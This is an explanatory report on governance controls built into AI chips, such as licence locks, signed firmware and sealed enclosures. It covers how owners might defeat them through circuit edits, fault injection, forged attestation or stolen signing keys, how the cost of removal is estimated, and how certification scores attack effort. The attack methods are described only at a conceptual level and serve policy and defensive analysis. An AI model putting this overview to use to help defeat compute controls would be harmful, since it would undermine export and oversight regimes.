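# The cost of removing governance controls built into AI chips

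## Controls built into chips and the ways they are defeated

Developers train and run large AI systems on specialised processors called AI chips or accelerators. Only a few companies design and manufacture the most advanced chips, and training one leading system can take more than 100,000 of them, so governments have come to see chips as a way to restrict AI development. The United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Export rules are hard to enforce after a chip is sold, however, so several groups of researchers have proposed building part of the enforcement into the chip itself. A *built-in control* is a function in a chip, its firmware (the low-level code that runs it) or its package that limits or reports use on behalf of someone other than the owner.

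Ordinary products already contain such controls. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the example of the iPhone, whose hardware keeps unauthorised applications off the phone. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites Intel's On Demand scheme, which keeps some functions of a processor locked until the customer buys a licence.

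One proposal for AI chips goes further and locks the whole device. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a chip that stops working unless it regularly receives an *operating licence*, a signed permission that expires. The chip generates a random number, which the owner forwards to an authoriser, such as a regulator. The authoriser signs a licence valid only for that number, using a private key that nobody else holds. A *security block*, a small circuit on the chip, checks the signature with the matching public key, which can verify signatures but cannot produce them. If the signature is valid, the block adds to a usage allowance. Every operation subtracts from the allowance, and at zero the block withholds a function the chip needs, such as addition or data routing. The allowance also resets to zero whenever the chip loses power. Petrie chose a lock that closes by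 default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown, shielded place without an internet connection.

The authoriser might stop issuing licences, for example because the owner smuggled the chip or because a government left an agreement. The owner would still have the chip and could tamper with it in private, using any equipment they can afford. Most work on chip security has aimed to protect users' secrets from outsiders, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that in this case the user may be the attacker.

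### Where a control can sit

The cheapest place to put a control is in software that the customer installs, such as a driver or the program that manages a cluster of chips. Such software already provides much information about how a cluster is set up. O'Gara and colleagues consider it an open question whether a regulator could use it for enforcement without making the controls easy to bypass. An owner with full control of the machine can often install different software instead.

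Firmware is harder to replace. *Signed firmware* carries the manufacturer's digital signature, and a chip with secure boot checks that signature at start-up and will not run altered code. This check and all later ones depend on a *root of trust*, usually a key and a little code that the manufacturer fixes in the hardware and that nothing else on the chip verifies. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, proposed a licence check in signed firmware because an update could add it to chips already sold, and roughly estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. An owner could avoid the licence check by loading firmware that the manufacturer signed before the check existed. To prevent this, the chip keeps a counter of the oldest version it may accept, and the counter can only go up. A flawed release stays usable on every chip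 whose counter has not yet moved past it.

Some boards carry a separate security chip. Nvidia's documentation for the H100, which Petrie quotes, describes a device that authenticates the firmware before the main processor can start. A small chip with few tasks tends to have fewer hidden flaws than a large processor, and it keeps its keys away from the code that customers run. But its signals cross wiring that the owner can reach, and the owner may be able to swap the part. O'Gara and colleagues suggest pairing, in which components compare identifiers and stop working if the combination is unfamiliar. Swapping parts is a practical concern, and they cite reports from 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for use in data centres.

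Moving the control onto the die, the piece of silicon that carries the processor, removes the exposed wiring. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) outlines a hardened security module for every high-performance data-centre AI chip, which would block the chip from operating without current firmware and, where a rule requires one, a current licence. Because a single module is a single target, Petrie's 2025 design spreads thousands of security blocks across the die. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that this design also has a weakness, because each block is exposed with no hardened boundary around it. Ansari rates a third option, the usage counters already present on AI chips, as the weakest against a hostile owner, because firmware can reach the counters and engineers designed them for debugging.

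The remaining option is a sealed enclosure around the chip. The best-known proposal of this type is *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEG. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), the memo that set out the idea, puts a second processor next to the accelerator, inside a casing that senses intrusion and can permanently disable the device. A later technical report, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), gives this processor direct access to the accelerator's data path, so its checks need not rely on the accelerator's internal workings. An enclosure lets a designer concentrate the defences in one perimeter, but Ansari notes that it also creates a single point of failure. Enclosures are also hard to engineer. AI chips draw hundreds of watts, and the heat has to escape through the casing. The sensors need power even during shipment. In a cluster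 of thousands of chips, a small rate of false alarms could interrupt training.

### Four ways of defeating a control

*Removing* a control means taking it out or disabling it. A fresh installation may be enough to remove a control in customer software. If the control is on the die, the owner may need a *focused ion beam*, a laboratory tool that cuts and deposits material at very small scale and so can sever or add connections on a finished chip. Semiconductor manufacturers need similar methods to find out why chips fail, which keeps the equipment on the market, and O'Gara and colleagues report that it is getting cheaper.

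*Bypassing* a control means getting round it while leaving it intact. One technique is *fault injection*, in which the attacker disturbs a running chip, for example through its power supply or with a laser, to cause an error. If the error occurs during the licence check, the chip may skip the check and run as if the licence were valid. Other bypasses need no laboratory. For example, an owner might rewrite a workload to use only parts of the chip that no security block guards, so Petrie wants auditors to trace every data path in the layout before manufacture.

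An owner can defeat a control by *feeding it false information*, because the control can act only on the information it receives. The owner might tamper with the wires that carry a meter's readings, or restore an earlier state of the chip's memory so that a used licence looks unused. Controls that report to someone outside also depend on *attestation*, a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the software it runs. The chip signs the statement with its own private key, and the recipient checks the signature against a register of public keys. An owner who extracts the private key can sign any statement. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel treat this as a weakness of location checks and propose identifying the chip by physical characteristics of its hardware instead.

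Designers often propose to protect the measurements and the key with a *trusted execution environment*, a part of a processor meant to keep data and code safe from the machine's operator. Cloud companies use these environments to run customers' programs without being able to read the customers' data, which is a less demanding use than the one considered here. CNAS warns that commercial versions do not usually withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and the research organisation RAND, in a report quoted by Ansari, says the same of the features on current AI chips.

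The last way is *stealing the authority* behind the control. Someone who obtains the regulator's private key can issue unlimited licences, and the chip will accept them because it cannot distinguish them from genuine ones. The manufacturer's firmware key is as valuable, since it makes altered firmware look official. An attacker who works for the manufacturer need not break into anything, and in his 2024 design Petrie considers an employee who plants a back door or produces a modified version.

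These methods differ greatly in how many chips a single success affects. A *class break* is a single discovery that defeats the control on every chip of a type. Stealing a signing key achieves this unless the authoriser has used different keys for different batches. A flaw in firmware or in the logic of the licence check can also lead to a class break, whether the owner uses it to remove, bypass or deceive the control, because every chip runs the same code and the exploit is a file that can be copied. Physical edits must be repeated on each chip, even after the attacker has learned where to cut, and Ansari considers it economically implausible even for a state to edit or probe thousands of chips one at a time. Extracting a chip's private key likewise defeats the control on that chip alone, provided that the manufacturer gave each chip a different key. Fault injection falls in between because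 the attacker finds the right disturbance once but must apply it to each device, although a fault that exposes a shared secret could lead to a class break.

A class break can also begin before the owner receives the chip. Ansari regards supply-chain compromise as the more serious threat posed by states, since a back door inserted during design or manufacturing would affect a whole production run.

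### What removal costs

The *removal cost* is the extra cost of obtaining a working chip free of its control, including failed attempts and ruined chips. "Removal" here covers all four ways of defeating a control, because the owner cares about the result, not the method. Part of the removal cost is the *one-off cost* of finding a working method, which includes salaries, laboratory time, chips sacrificed in the search and perhaps a bribe. The *per-chip cost* is what the attacker spends again on every further chip.

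A little algebra shows how these combine. Let F be the one-off cost, N the number of chips the attacker frees, c the cost of one attempt, P the price of a chip and s the share of attempts that succeed. If every failed attempt ruins the chip, one working chip takes 1/s attempts on average and destroys (1 − s)/s other chips along the way. With L for whatever the freed chip has lost in value, the average removal cost per working chip is

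F/N + c/s + P(1 − s)/s + L.

In an invented example, finding a method costs $10 million, each attempt costs $2,000, a chip costs $30,000 and four in five attempts succeed. Leaving L aside, an attacker who frees 10,000 chips pays $11,000 per chip ($1,000 + $2,500 + $7,500). An attacker who frees only 100 pays $110,000 per chip, more than three times the chip's price. In a class break through a stolen key or a firmware flaw, c is close to zero and s is close to one, so the cost per chip is almost entirely F/N, which falls as more chips are freed.

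N can be smaller than the number of chips the owner wants to use. O'Gara and colleagues observe that if a control limits how many chips may work together, a few compromised devices might connect clusters that otherwise obey the limit. The owner would then pay to remove the control only from those devices, but would benefit across the whole installation.

The term L stands for losses that have no listed price. A chip whose controls have been removed may run more slowly or lose the manufacturer's support. Petrie suggests that sellers could make the licensing firmware a condition of the warranty, and that regulators could make it a condition of favourable treatment for future purchases. An owner who depends on either could then lose it by removing the firmware, even if the technical work is easy.

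Delay also adds to the cost of removing a chip's controls. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an AI accelerator has a working life of about three years, so an owner who spends six months removing the controls loses a sixth of it. If manufacturers fix known flaws in each new generation, attackers also have to pay much of the one-off cost again about every two years.

Exposure, the risk of discovery and its consequences, is the hardest part of the removal cost to estimate because it depends on who owns the chip. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, the attacker spends little and is very anxious to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, the attacker will spend heavily but still wants to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial setting, the attacker does not mind being discovered, so exposure adds nothing to that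 owner's removal cost.

The usual terms for tampering correspond to these parts. O'Gara and colleagues call a measure *tamper-resistant* if it raises the cost of tampering beyond the budgets of some relevant attackers but not all of them. Such measures mostly affect one-off and per-chip costs. A *tamper-evident* measure lets an inspector notice an attack quickly and cheaply but does not prevent it, so it adds to exposure only where somebody inspects. A *tamper-respondent* measure (more commonly called *tamper-responsive* elsewhere) reacts to detected tampering, for example by deleting keys when someone opens the enclosure, and so raises the number of ruined chips. They use *tamper-proof* to mean only that tampering is impossible within the capabilities and budget of any relevant attacker. The flexHEG memo sets a stricter aim, that no technically viable bypass should leave the device in working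 order, which would make s zero for everyone in the formula above.

The cost of removing a control is separate from the cost of building it. The manufacturer pays for research, testing and any additional components, and CNAS estimated that adequate security would take leading firms between 18 months and four years of work. Honest customers also have to deal with false alarms and with enclosures that keep their own technicians away from a faulty chip. Spending more on a control does not reliably make it more expensive to remove. An expensive enclosure gives no protection against an owner who has a copy of the signing key. Requiring two of three regulators to sign every licence would make stealing the necessary keys much harder, while adding little to the cost of the chip.

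## Why the cost of removal is used as the test

Nobody knows how to build a chip that stays secure against every attacker who owns it. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open problem. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) notes that users of trusted execution environments must trust the manufacturer and anyone with physical access to the machine, so these environments do not solve the problem. Rohlf (2024), in an essay on hardware controls for AI, writes that all hardware approaches are open to physical attacks, which a state able to acquire many of the devices can usually carry out.

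No design is perfectly secure, so researchers compare the cost of removing a control with the cost of the attacker's best alternative way to get the same computing power. A control gives adequate *assurance*, or justified confidence that it will hold, against a particular attacker if removing it costs more than that alternative. Buyers of safes similarly compare how long each model would delay a burglar with good tools. Governments considering a mutual limit on AI development need this confidence in advance, since each would otherwise worry that the other will break the limit first.

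The test already appears in draft legal text. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, let companies sell more chips abroad without individual licences if the chips have approved security features. Under his draft rule, the features must be tamper-resistant or tamper-evident, and also costly to circumvent. One example is a feature that takes significant time or money to remove, in proportion to the number of chips altered. The exporter would have to show that each chip model meets these requirements, and the bureau could withdraw its approval if the features later proved weak.

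### The attacker's alternatives

The simplest alternative to removing a control is to comply with it. A company that can get an operating licence pays any fee, files the reports and accepts the limits on use. If all this costs $2,000 over the life of a chip and removal costs $5,000, the company has no financial reason to attack the control. If the regulator has refused a licence, the owner can comply only by leaving the chip idle and losing everything it could have earned. A removal cost higher than the cost of complying may therefore deter a company looking for savings but not a smuggler who can't get a licence.

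An attacker may also be able to buy a chip without the control. Rohlf argues that a control gives no protection unless every chip covered by the export rules has one, because attackers will get the computing power they need in the easiest way available. Ansari cites a CNAS estimate that controlled chips would take about four years after development to become sufficiently widespread, and uncontrolled chips would remain in circulation throughout that time.

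Getting uncontrolled chips can be cheap. In 2025 Burga described a US licence exception that let a firm in a partially restricted country import up to 1,700 Nvidia H100s, or their equivalent, each year without an export licence. Those chips were worth $42.5 million, or $25,000 each. A smuggler could set up a shell company online for as little as a few thousand dollars. If it cost $5,000, it would add about $3 to the cost of each chip. Burga wanted to lower the limit to 200 chips for less trusted destinations unless the chips had approved security features. At that limit, the shell company would add $25 per chip. Transport, middlemen and the risk of prosecution are all bigger burdens, but a smuggler who can still get uncontrolled chips has little reason to spend thousands of dollars on removing a control.

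Someone who rents computing power doesn't need to own a chip. Cloud companies can turn customers away, but Ansari notes that a rejected customer can split the work among several providers or jurisdictions. He cites a RAND model in which the training of BLOOM, a large language model, could in theory have been hidden as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each.

The cost of removing a control is easier to compare with the cost of renting a chip when both are expressed per hour. Over the three-year working life that O'Gara and colleagues assume, a chip is available for about 26,000 hours. Removal therefore adds about 19 cents an hour if it costs $5,000, and slightly more than a dollar an hour if it costs $28,000. An attacker will rent and leave the control alone if renting costs less per hour than owning a chip and removing its control.

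Very few attackers could make a chip themselves. Ansari cites a 2023 count of fewer than two dozen plants able to produce chips below 14 nanometres. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced processors, and its only competitors are Samsung and Intel. The most demanding form of the criterion requires removal to be about as hard as making the chip. Making the control even harder to remove would add little, because anyone able to remove it could make chips without it.

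A removal cost equal to the chip's price does not meet this benchmark. A buyer can get a finished chip for $25,000 only because a manufacturer has already built the plant and spread its cost over millions of chips. An attacker who pays $25,000 for removal may need only a laboratory. The benchmark also changes as more countries learn to make advanced chips. Ansari compares assessments of China that range from "generations behind" in important equipment to domestic chips approaching parity with recent Western designs. As a country's own chips improve, its government has less need to remove controls from imported ones, and the controls have less influence over it.

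A control can pass the test without keeping computing power from anyone, because an attacker will smuggle chips instead if that costs less than removing the control. Passing the test shows only that removing the control is not the easiest way around the policy.

### The price of an unlocked chip

The formula for removal cost in the previous section left out what the attacker pays for the chip that ends up working. Adding that price back, and ignoring any loss in the freed chip's value, gives the full cost of one working unlocked chip:

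(P + c)/s + F/N.

As before, P is the price of a chip, c is the cost of one attempt, s is the share of chips that survive, F is the one-off cost, and N is the number of working chips obtained. The removal cost is the total minus P.

The table below uses illustrative values. The $25,000 price follows from Burga's figures, and the $10 million one-off cost is invented. The $1,000 cost per attempt is an assumption, which the section on attacks against real chips examines.

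| Share of chips that survive | Working chips obtained | Cost of each unlocked chip | Removal cost per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10,000 | $29,900 | $4,900 |
| 50% | 10,000 | $53,000 | $28,000 |
| 90% | 100 | $129,000 | $104,000 |

In the first row, ruined chips account for about $2,800 of the $4,900, laboratory work for about $1,100, and the one-off cost for $1,000. A designer may therefore gain more by making the chip fragile under attack than by making each attempt expensive. Doubling the cost of an attempt would add about $1,100 to the removal cost, while lowering the survival rate from 90% to 80% would add about $3,600. Petrie uses this effect by placing the security circuits right beside the logic they guard, so that anyone who edits the circuits risks damaging the logic.

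The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion, and he aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. Such a project can spend $100,000 on each working chip, including the purchase, so it could easily afford the first two rows of the table. If the other values stayed the same, it would fail to obtain 10,000 working chips only if fewer than about 26% of the chips survived. At a survival rate of 90%, each attempt would have to cost more than about $64,000 to stop the project.

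These results depend heavily on the price of a locked chip. The risk of ruining chips is a strong deterrent only while locked chips are expensive, and they may be much cheaper than new ones because a chip that nobody will license is of little use to most buyers. If attackers can buy locked chips for $5,000 each and they ruin half of them, each unlocked chip costs $13,000, about half the price of a new H100.

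### Kinds of attacker and the chance of detection

Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers. Commercial firms that want to avoid licence fees or reporting would mostly look for weaknesses in firmware or in the licence check, or rearrange their workloads so that monitoring software does not recognise them. Well-resourced groups outside government, working in permissive jurisdictions, could also attack the hardware. They can buy equipment that infers secret keys from a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions, or that disturbs the power supply during a licence check. Ansari expects them to do this selectively rather than at industrial scale. States have laboratories built for analysing failed semiconductors, where specialists can edit circuits, probe individual wires and reverse-engineer a whole chip.

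Ansari proposes that, for the first two tiers, removing the controls should cost more than complying with them. For states, he asks only that tampering leave evidence that others can find later by inspecting the chips, cutting samples open or checking an installation's chips against a register.

The standard for the middle tier is hard to apply. Many groups in that tier could not get a licence at any price, so the cost of removal should be compared with the cost of smuggling or renting. Ansari also doesn't specify a budget for each tier. Petrie's $1 billion project is not a state, but it could pay for much of the equipment that Ansari associates with states.

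Ansari takes the standard for states from nuclear safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tracks the nuclear material that governments declare, inspects their sites, and uses remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. These measures make it more likely that other governments will find out if a government diverts material, though they do not physically prevent it. Similarly, a government that has signed an agreement on chips might be able to defeat the controls on its own chips, but would have to expect discovery.

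Ansari acknowledges that the comparison has limits. The IAEA works with the consent of the governments it inspects, and it cannot switch off a nuclear plant remotely, whereas a regulator could switch off a chip by withholding its licence. Consent also matters for the removal test, because a government that secretly uses smuggled chips will not invite inspectors to look at them, and evidence of tampering may go undiscovered in a data centre for years. Ansari's standard for states therefore suits a treaty with inspections much better than it suits export controls against an unwilling government.

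Where inspectors do have access, they do not need to examine every chip. Suppose an owner has altered 5% of the chips in a large installation, and inspectors choose 60 chips at random. The probability that all 60 are unaltered is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of picking at least one altered chip. This chance is nearly the same whether the installation contains 10,000 chips or 100,000.

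This calculation assumes that the check always detects an altered chip. If it detects only half of them, the chance of discovery falls to 78%, and if it detects one in ten, to 26%. The check may also flag unaltered chips by mistake. If it does this for one unaltered chip in 100, an inspection of 60 unaltered chips has a 45% chance of at least one false alarm.

Sampling also works badly when the owner needs to alter very few chips. As the previous section described, a few altered chips might be enough to connect clusters that otherwise stay within a size limit. If an owner has altered 10 chips out of 10,000, a sample of 60 has about a 6% chance of including any of them.

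Taking chips apart and imaging their circuits may be the most reliable check. Petrie recommends doing this to a sample of newly made chips to find back doors. At $25,000 per chip, testing 60 chips this way would destroy $1.5 million of hardware. Brundage and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, include destructive testing in the highest levels of their scheme for auditing AI developers, and consider those levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

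The risk of discovery adds an expected loss to the cost of removal. If q is the probability of discovery, K is everything the owner would then lose, and N is the number of altered chips, the added cost per altered chip is qK/N. Suppose an owner with 10,000 chips has altered 500 of them and would forfeit the whole installation, worth $250 million, if discovered. With a 95% chance of discovery, the added cost is $475,000 per altered chip. The technical part of the removal cost is only about $24,000 per chip at a 90% survival rate, even with the one-off cost spread over just 500 chips. Inspections therefore deter this owner far more than the hardware does, but they don't deter owners who can refuse to hand over the chips.

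Removing the controls is also easier to detect when it often destroys the chip. If half the chips survive, an owner who ends up with 10,000 working chips without controls has destroyed another 10,000. If a register lists all 20,000, the owner has to explain what happened to the destroyed ones.

Registers and inspections also burden honest owners, and a regulator can add only so many of them. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, quoted by Ansari, warn that intrusive governance of computing power risks infringing civil liberties, and that central control of it could entrench existing imbalances of power.

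### Objections to the criterion

A government that believes an AI system will give it a military advantage may be willing to pay many times the market price for the computing power. Rohlf expects anyone who wants to defeat an export-control mechanism to invest far more than people have invested in removing Apple's restrictions from iPhones. In the first row of the table, removing the controls from 10,000 chips costs about $49 million, which many governments could afford.

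Ansari judges that editing thousands of chips is economically implausible even for states, and must therefore be assuming values much less favourable to the attacker than those in the table. A shortage of suitable machines could also be the obstacle. If each chip took a full day on one machine, a government with 100 machines would need 100 days to edit 10,000 chips. With five machines, it would need more than five years, which is longer than the chips' working life.

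Defenders of the criterion can reply that even a rich government will choose the cheapest way to get computing power, so removal needs to cost more than smuggling, renting or domestic production, but not more than the computing power is worth to the government. This is correct, but it shows only that the government would leave the control in place. The government would still get its computing power by another route unless someone closed that route too.

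Burga would not export controlled chips to China or Russia, because motivated states might circumvent any such mechanism. He proposes instead to tighten the rules for chips without security features and keep the existing limit for chips with them. If the features failed, exports would be no less restricted than before. A government that lifted a ban because it trusted a control would lose much more if the control failed, so it should demand a much higher removal cost.

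Another objection is that a removal cost calculated per chip is a poor guide to the cost of a class break, an attack that works on all the chips. Rohlf therefore wants the cost of an attack to grow at least in proportion to the number of chips. Burga's draft rule gives such scaling as an example of what would make a security feature costly to circumvent.

Removal costs less per chip when a one-time expense is spread over more chips. If stealing a signing key costs $10 million and the attacker uses it on 10,000 chips, removal costs $1,000 per chip. On 100,000 chips, it costs $100 per chip. The discoverer of a firmware flaw may also publish it, letting others use it for almost nothing. A commercial firm could then use a method that only a state could have afforded to develop.

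Petrie suggests using a separate signing key for each batch of chips, which would limit the damage from a theft. With batches of 1,000 chips, an attacker who wanted 10,000 would have to steal ten keys. If each theft cost $10 million, removal would cost $10,000 per chip. The benefit would disappear if the authoriser stored all ten keys where a thief could take them together.

Petrie also argues that thousands of independent security blocks reverse the usual advantage of attackers, who normally have to succeed only once but here must defeat most of the blocks without damaging the chip. The argument holds for physical edits and fault injection but not for a logical flaw that all the blocks share, so Petrie suggests mixing blocks with different designs and different cryptographic methods. Even then, an estimate of removal cost covers only the known methods of attack, because nobody can reliably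 estimate the cost of an attack that uses an undiscovered flaw.

The test also treats cost as fixed, although it tends to fall. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study of how to keep dangerous AI capabilities from untrustworthy actors, models actors who weigh a capability's value against the cost of acquiring it. Once a developer demonstrates a capability, reproducing it becomes cheaper as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. More actors then find it worth acquiring, even if policy hasn't changed.

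A built-in control can become more expensive to remove per chip even as the total cost of removal falls, so a regulator who looked only at the cost per chip would wrongly think the control had become stronger. Suppose better algorithms let an attacker train the same system with 2,500 chips instead of 10,000. With the values from the first row of the table, removal now costs $7,900 per chip instead of $4,900, because the one-off cost is spread over fewer chips. The attacker's total cost of removal falls from $49 million to $20 million.

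Sytsma concludes that measures which raise the cost of acquisition give defenders only a limited time. He recommends using that time to build defences downstream, around the other things an attacker needs to turn an AI capability into harm. A built-in control can still be useful if it holds for the working life of the chip, and the manufacturer can strengthen the control in the next generation. But the cost of removal measured when a chip goes on sale is a poor guide to the cost two years later, when someone else may have published a method.

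A single cost figure does not show who could carry out the removal. Two methods might each cost $5,000 per chip, but one might require a program that any technician can run, and the other a rare machine and a specialist with years of training on it. Most companies could not use the second method at any price, while a state may already employ the specialist. In Sytsma's framework, measures that raise costs mostly change the decisions of actors for whom the capability is close to not being worth acquiring. They have little effect on a state that values the capability at ten times its cost, or on a small company that could never have afforded it. A useful estimate therefore specifies the attacker, the number of chips and the date, and separates money from time, skill and access to equipment, as security certification already does when scoring an attack.

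## How security certification scores the effort of an attack

Laboratories that test bank cards, electronic passports and similar devices rate the effort of an attack in points rather than money. They work under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. An evaluator tries to break the product, works out what each successful attack requires, and converts those requirements to points. The total is the *attack potential*, and the product's rating depends on the attack with the lowest total.

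*Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, contains the current European scoring rules. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) made version 2 of these rules binding for certifications that begin on or after 29 December 2025.

### The factors and their points

Evaluators score every factor twice, once for *identification*, the work of finding an attack and showing that it succeeds, and once for *exploitation*, the work of repeating it on another copy of the product. In the table, the identification score comes before each slash and the exploitation score after it.

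| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | under an hour 0/0; under a day 1/3; under a week 2/4; under a month 3/6; over a month 5/8; over four months 6/10 |
| Expertise | layman 0/0; proficient 2/2; expert 5/4; experts in several fields 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the product | public 0/0; restricted 2/2; sensitive 4/3; critical 6/5 |
| Samples needed | under 10: 0/0; under 30: 1/2; under 100: 2/4; over 100: 3/6 |
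| Equipment | none 0/0; standard 1/2; specialised 3/4; bespoke 5/6; several bespoke tools 7/8 |
| Special samples | public or not needed 0; restricted 2; sensitive 5; critical 9 (identification only) |

A proficient attacker can follow a written procedure, while an expert can invent or adapt one, or operate a tool as difficult to use as a focused ion beam. Product knowledge counts as restricted if outsiders get it under a confidentiality agreement, and as critical if only a few teams inside the company may see it. Information known to only a handful of people is graded higher still and scores nine points.

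Equipment is the only factor that ENISA ties to money. Tools that cost up to €10,000 are standard, those up to €200,000 are specialised, and anything above that is bespoke. A bench for disturbing a chip's power supply is standard, a high-end laser bench is specialised, and a high-end focused ion beam is bespoke.

Special samples are chips with some protections switched off, or with secrets that the evaluator already knows. Developers lend them to evaluators to save time, and the points reflect how hard it would be for an outsider to get the same advantage. ENISA gives keys for signing firmware updates as an example of a critical secret, which is worth nine points.

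A product whose easiest attack scores 15 points or less gets no rating. A score of 16 to 20 means the product resists attackers of basic potential, 21 to 24 enhanced-basic, 25 to 30 moderate, and 31 or more high. ENISA expects an attack that uses bespoke equipment to rate as at least moderate, whatever its total score. The smart-card rules assume that the attacker has the product and can work on it for as long as necessary, which is also true of the owner of an AI chip.

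### Finding an attack and repeating it

Identification corresponds to the one-off cost of removing a control, and exploitation corresponds to the cost per chip. ENISA separates the two because users of certified products need to know what happens once somebody publishes the method. It assumes that a different attacker repeats the attack with complete instructions, though it acknowledges that rival criminals may not share their work.

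Suppose a laboratory uses a focused ion beam to disable the licence-checking circuit on an AI chip. The laboratory has no inside information, so it must first reverse-engineer the circuit. An evaluator might score this attack as follows.

| Factor | Finding the method | Points | Repeating it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Over a month | 5 | Under a day | 3 |
| Expertise | Experts in two fields | 7 | One expert | 4 |
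| Knowledge of the chip | Public | 0 | Public | 0 |
| Samples needed | Between 10 and 29 | 1 | Under 10 | 0 |
| Equipment | Two bespoke tools | 7 | One bespoke tool | 6 |
| Special samples | Not needed | 0 | Not applicable | – |
| **Total** | | **20** | | **13** |

The sum is 33, so the chip resists even attackers of high potential if no easier attack exists. After the laboratory publishes its instructions, anyone who follows them only has to repeat the attack, which scores 13 points. ENISA rates only the sum of both columns, so it gives no rating for these 13 points.

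A formal re-evaluation would add points for identification to the existing 13, because a newcomer would still have to show once that the published method works. With the instructions, one expert might do this in less than a day with one bespoke tool, which gives 11 points. The new total of 24 falls in the enhanced-basic band, but the rating stays at moderate because that is the minimum for an attack that uses bespoke equipment. The rating is still one band lower than before, although the chip has not changed.

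A class break lowers the score. If attackers extract a secret master key that every chip shares, ENISA awards no points for exploitation, because the attack instructions can include the key. With the same 20 points for the initial work, the total would be only 20. The rating would still be moderate because that work used bespoke tools, even though each further chip would cost the attacker almost nothing.

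### Why points do not convert into money

The score does not depend on how many chips the attacker wants to remove the controls from. If a design with thousands of security blocks made each chip take three weeks to alter instead of a day, the exploitation score would rise by three points. But an attacker with a fixed number of machines could alter only about one-twentieth as many chips in the same time, which could decide whether the project was worth attempting.

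Ruined chips also have little effect on the score. An attacker who succeeds on 90% of chips needs an average of 1.1 chips per success, and one who succeeds on 20% needs five. Both would normally need fewer than ten samples, which adds no points to the score. But removal costs $4,900 per chip at a 90% survival rate and $106,000 at 20%, under the assumptions in the first row of the previous section's cost table.

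ENISA tells evaluators to consider what samples cost, but the points depend only on how many the attacker needs. Leaving out the price hardly matters for smart cards, because they are cheap, but a hundred H100s at $25,000 each cost $2.5 million.

A fragile package can add a few points if the developer includes it in the evaluation. In three hypothetical examples from ENISA, the same laser attack scores 18 on a bare chip. It scores 21 if the chip sits under another package and the attacker may destroy several samples while opening it, and 24 if the chip is glued to a second chip that it needs to work. ENISA counts access to the exposed back of a conventionally packaged chip as low effort, so an expensive AI package would add points only if it obstructed the attack.

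Equipment scores can be misleading when attackers rent their tools. The security engineer Ross Anderson reported in *Tamper Resistance* (2020) that a focused ion beam cost about a hundred dollars an hour to hire. ENISA allows evaluators to lower the category of a tool that attackers can rent, but purchase price remains the main guide. The expertise factor separately covers the skill needed to operate the tool, which may be scarcer than the tool itself.

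The scale also has no rating above "high". An attack would score 44 if finding it and repeating it each took experts in several fields more than four months and several bespoke tools, even with public information and few samples. It would get the same "high" rating as an attack that scored 31. A high rating therefore cannot show whether a control would stop a state or only a well-equipped criminal laboratory.

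### Sealed devices

A different scale applies to hardware in sealed casings, such as payment terminals and the modules that banks use to guard their keys. This hardware is closer to the enclosures that some researchers propose for AI chips. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) counts time in working hours, at 40 hours a week, and divides unattended machine time by three. The points for samples depend on whether the attacker needs a working device or only an empty casing to practise on, and evaluators also score the attacker's window of opportunity.

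Mao (2025), in *Assessing Security Levels Functional Interoperability*, used this scale to score an attack that resembles the bypass of a firmware licence check. The attacker disturbs the power supply so that the device accepts a forged firmware update. Mao gave 14 points for finding the attack and 14 for repeating it, a total of 28, and rated the resistance moderate. This total can't be compared with the 33 points in the smart-card example because the two scales assign points differently. For example, finding an attack that needs one expert scores two points for expertise on the sealed-device scale and five on the smart-card scale.

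Both totals depend on judgment. Evaluators often estimate the effort of repeating an attack without carrying it out in full. The developer can challenge the score, and the certification body decides if the developer and evaluators cannot agree.

### FIPS levels and classes of attacker

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the devices or components that store and use keys. It specifies the features a module must have at each of four levels, so a higher level does not correspond to a particular number of attack points. According to Anderson, the standard has been in force since September 2019 and takes its requirements from two international standards, including ISO 19790.

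| Level | Main physical requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-quality components with ordinary protective coatings |
| 2 | An opaque casing that shows traces of tampering, for example through seals |
| 3 | A strong casing or hard potting, and circuits that erase secret keys when someone opens a cover |
| 4 | Sensors around the whole module that detect penetration from any direction and erase the keys, with protection against abnormal temperature, abnormal voltage and induced faults |

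Earlier versions of the standard had a very wide gap between levels 3 and 4. IBM engineers had originally proposed six levels, but the government adopted only the first three and the last. Anderson writes that experts could often attack level 3 devices easily. Many of the better commercial products therefore aimed for an unofficial "level 3.5".

Erasing keys is a good response when the attacker wants the keys, but the owner of an AI chip wants its computing power. In Petrie's design, the licence-checking key is public, so there is no secret to steal, and an owner who has disconnected the lock no longer needs the key. A tamper response therefore protects a licence check only if the chip cannot compute after the erasure. A standard for AI chips would have to require this, though there is no reason for FIPS 140-3 to do so.

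IBM proposed an older classification in 1991, when it launched a security module called the 4753. It sorted attackers into three classes:

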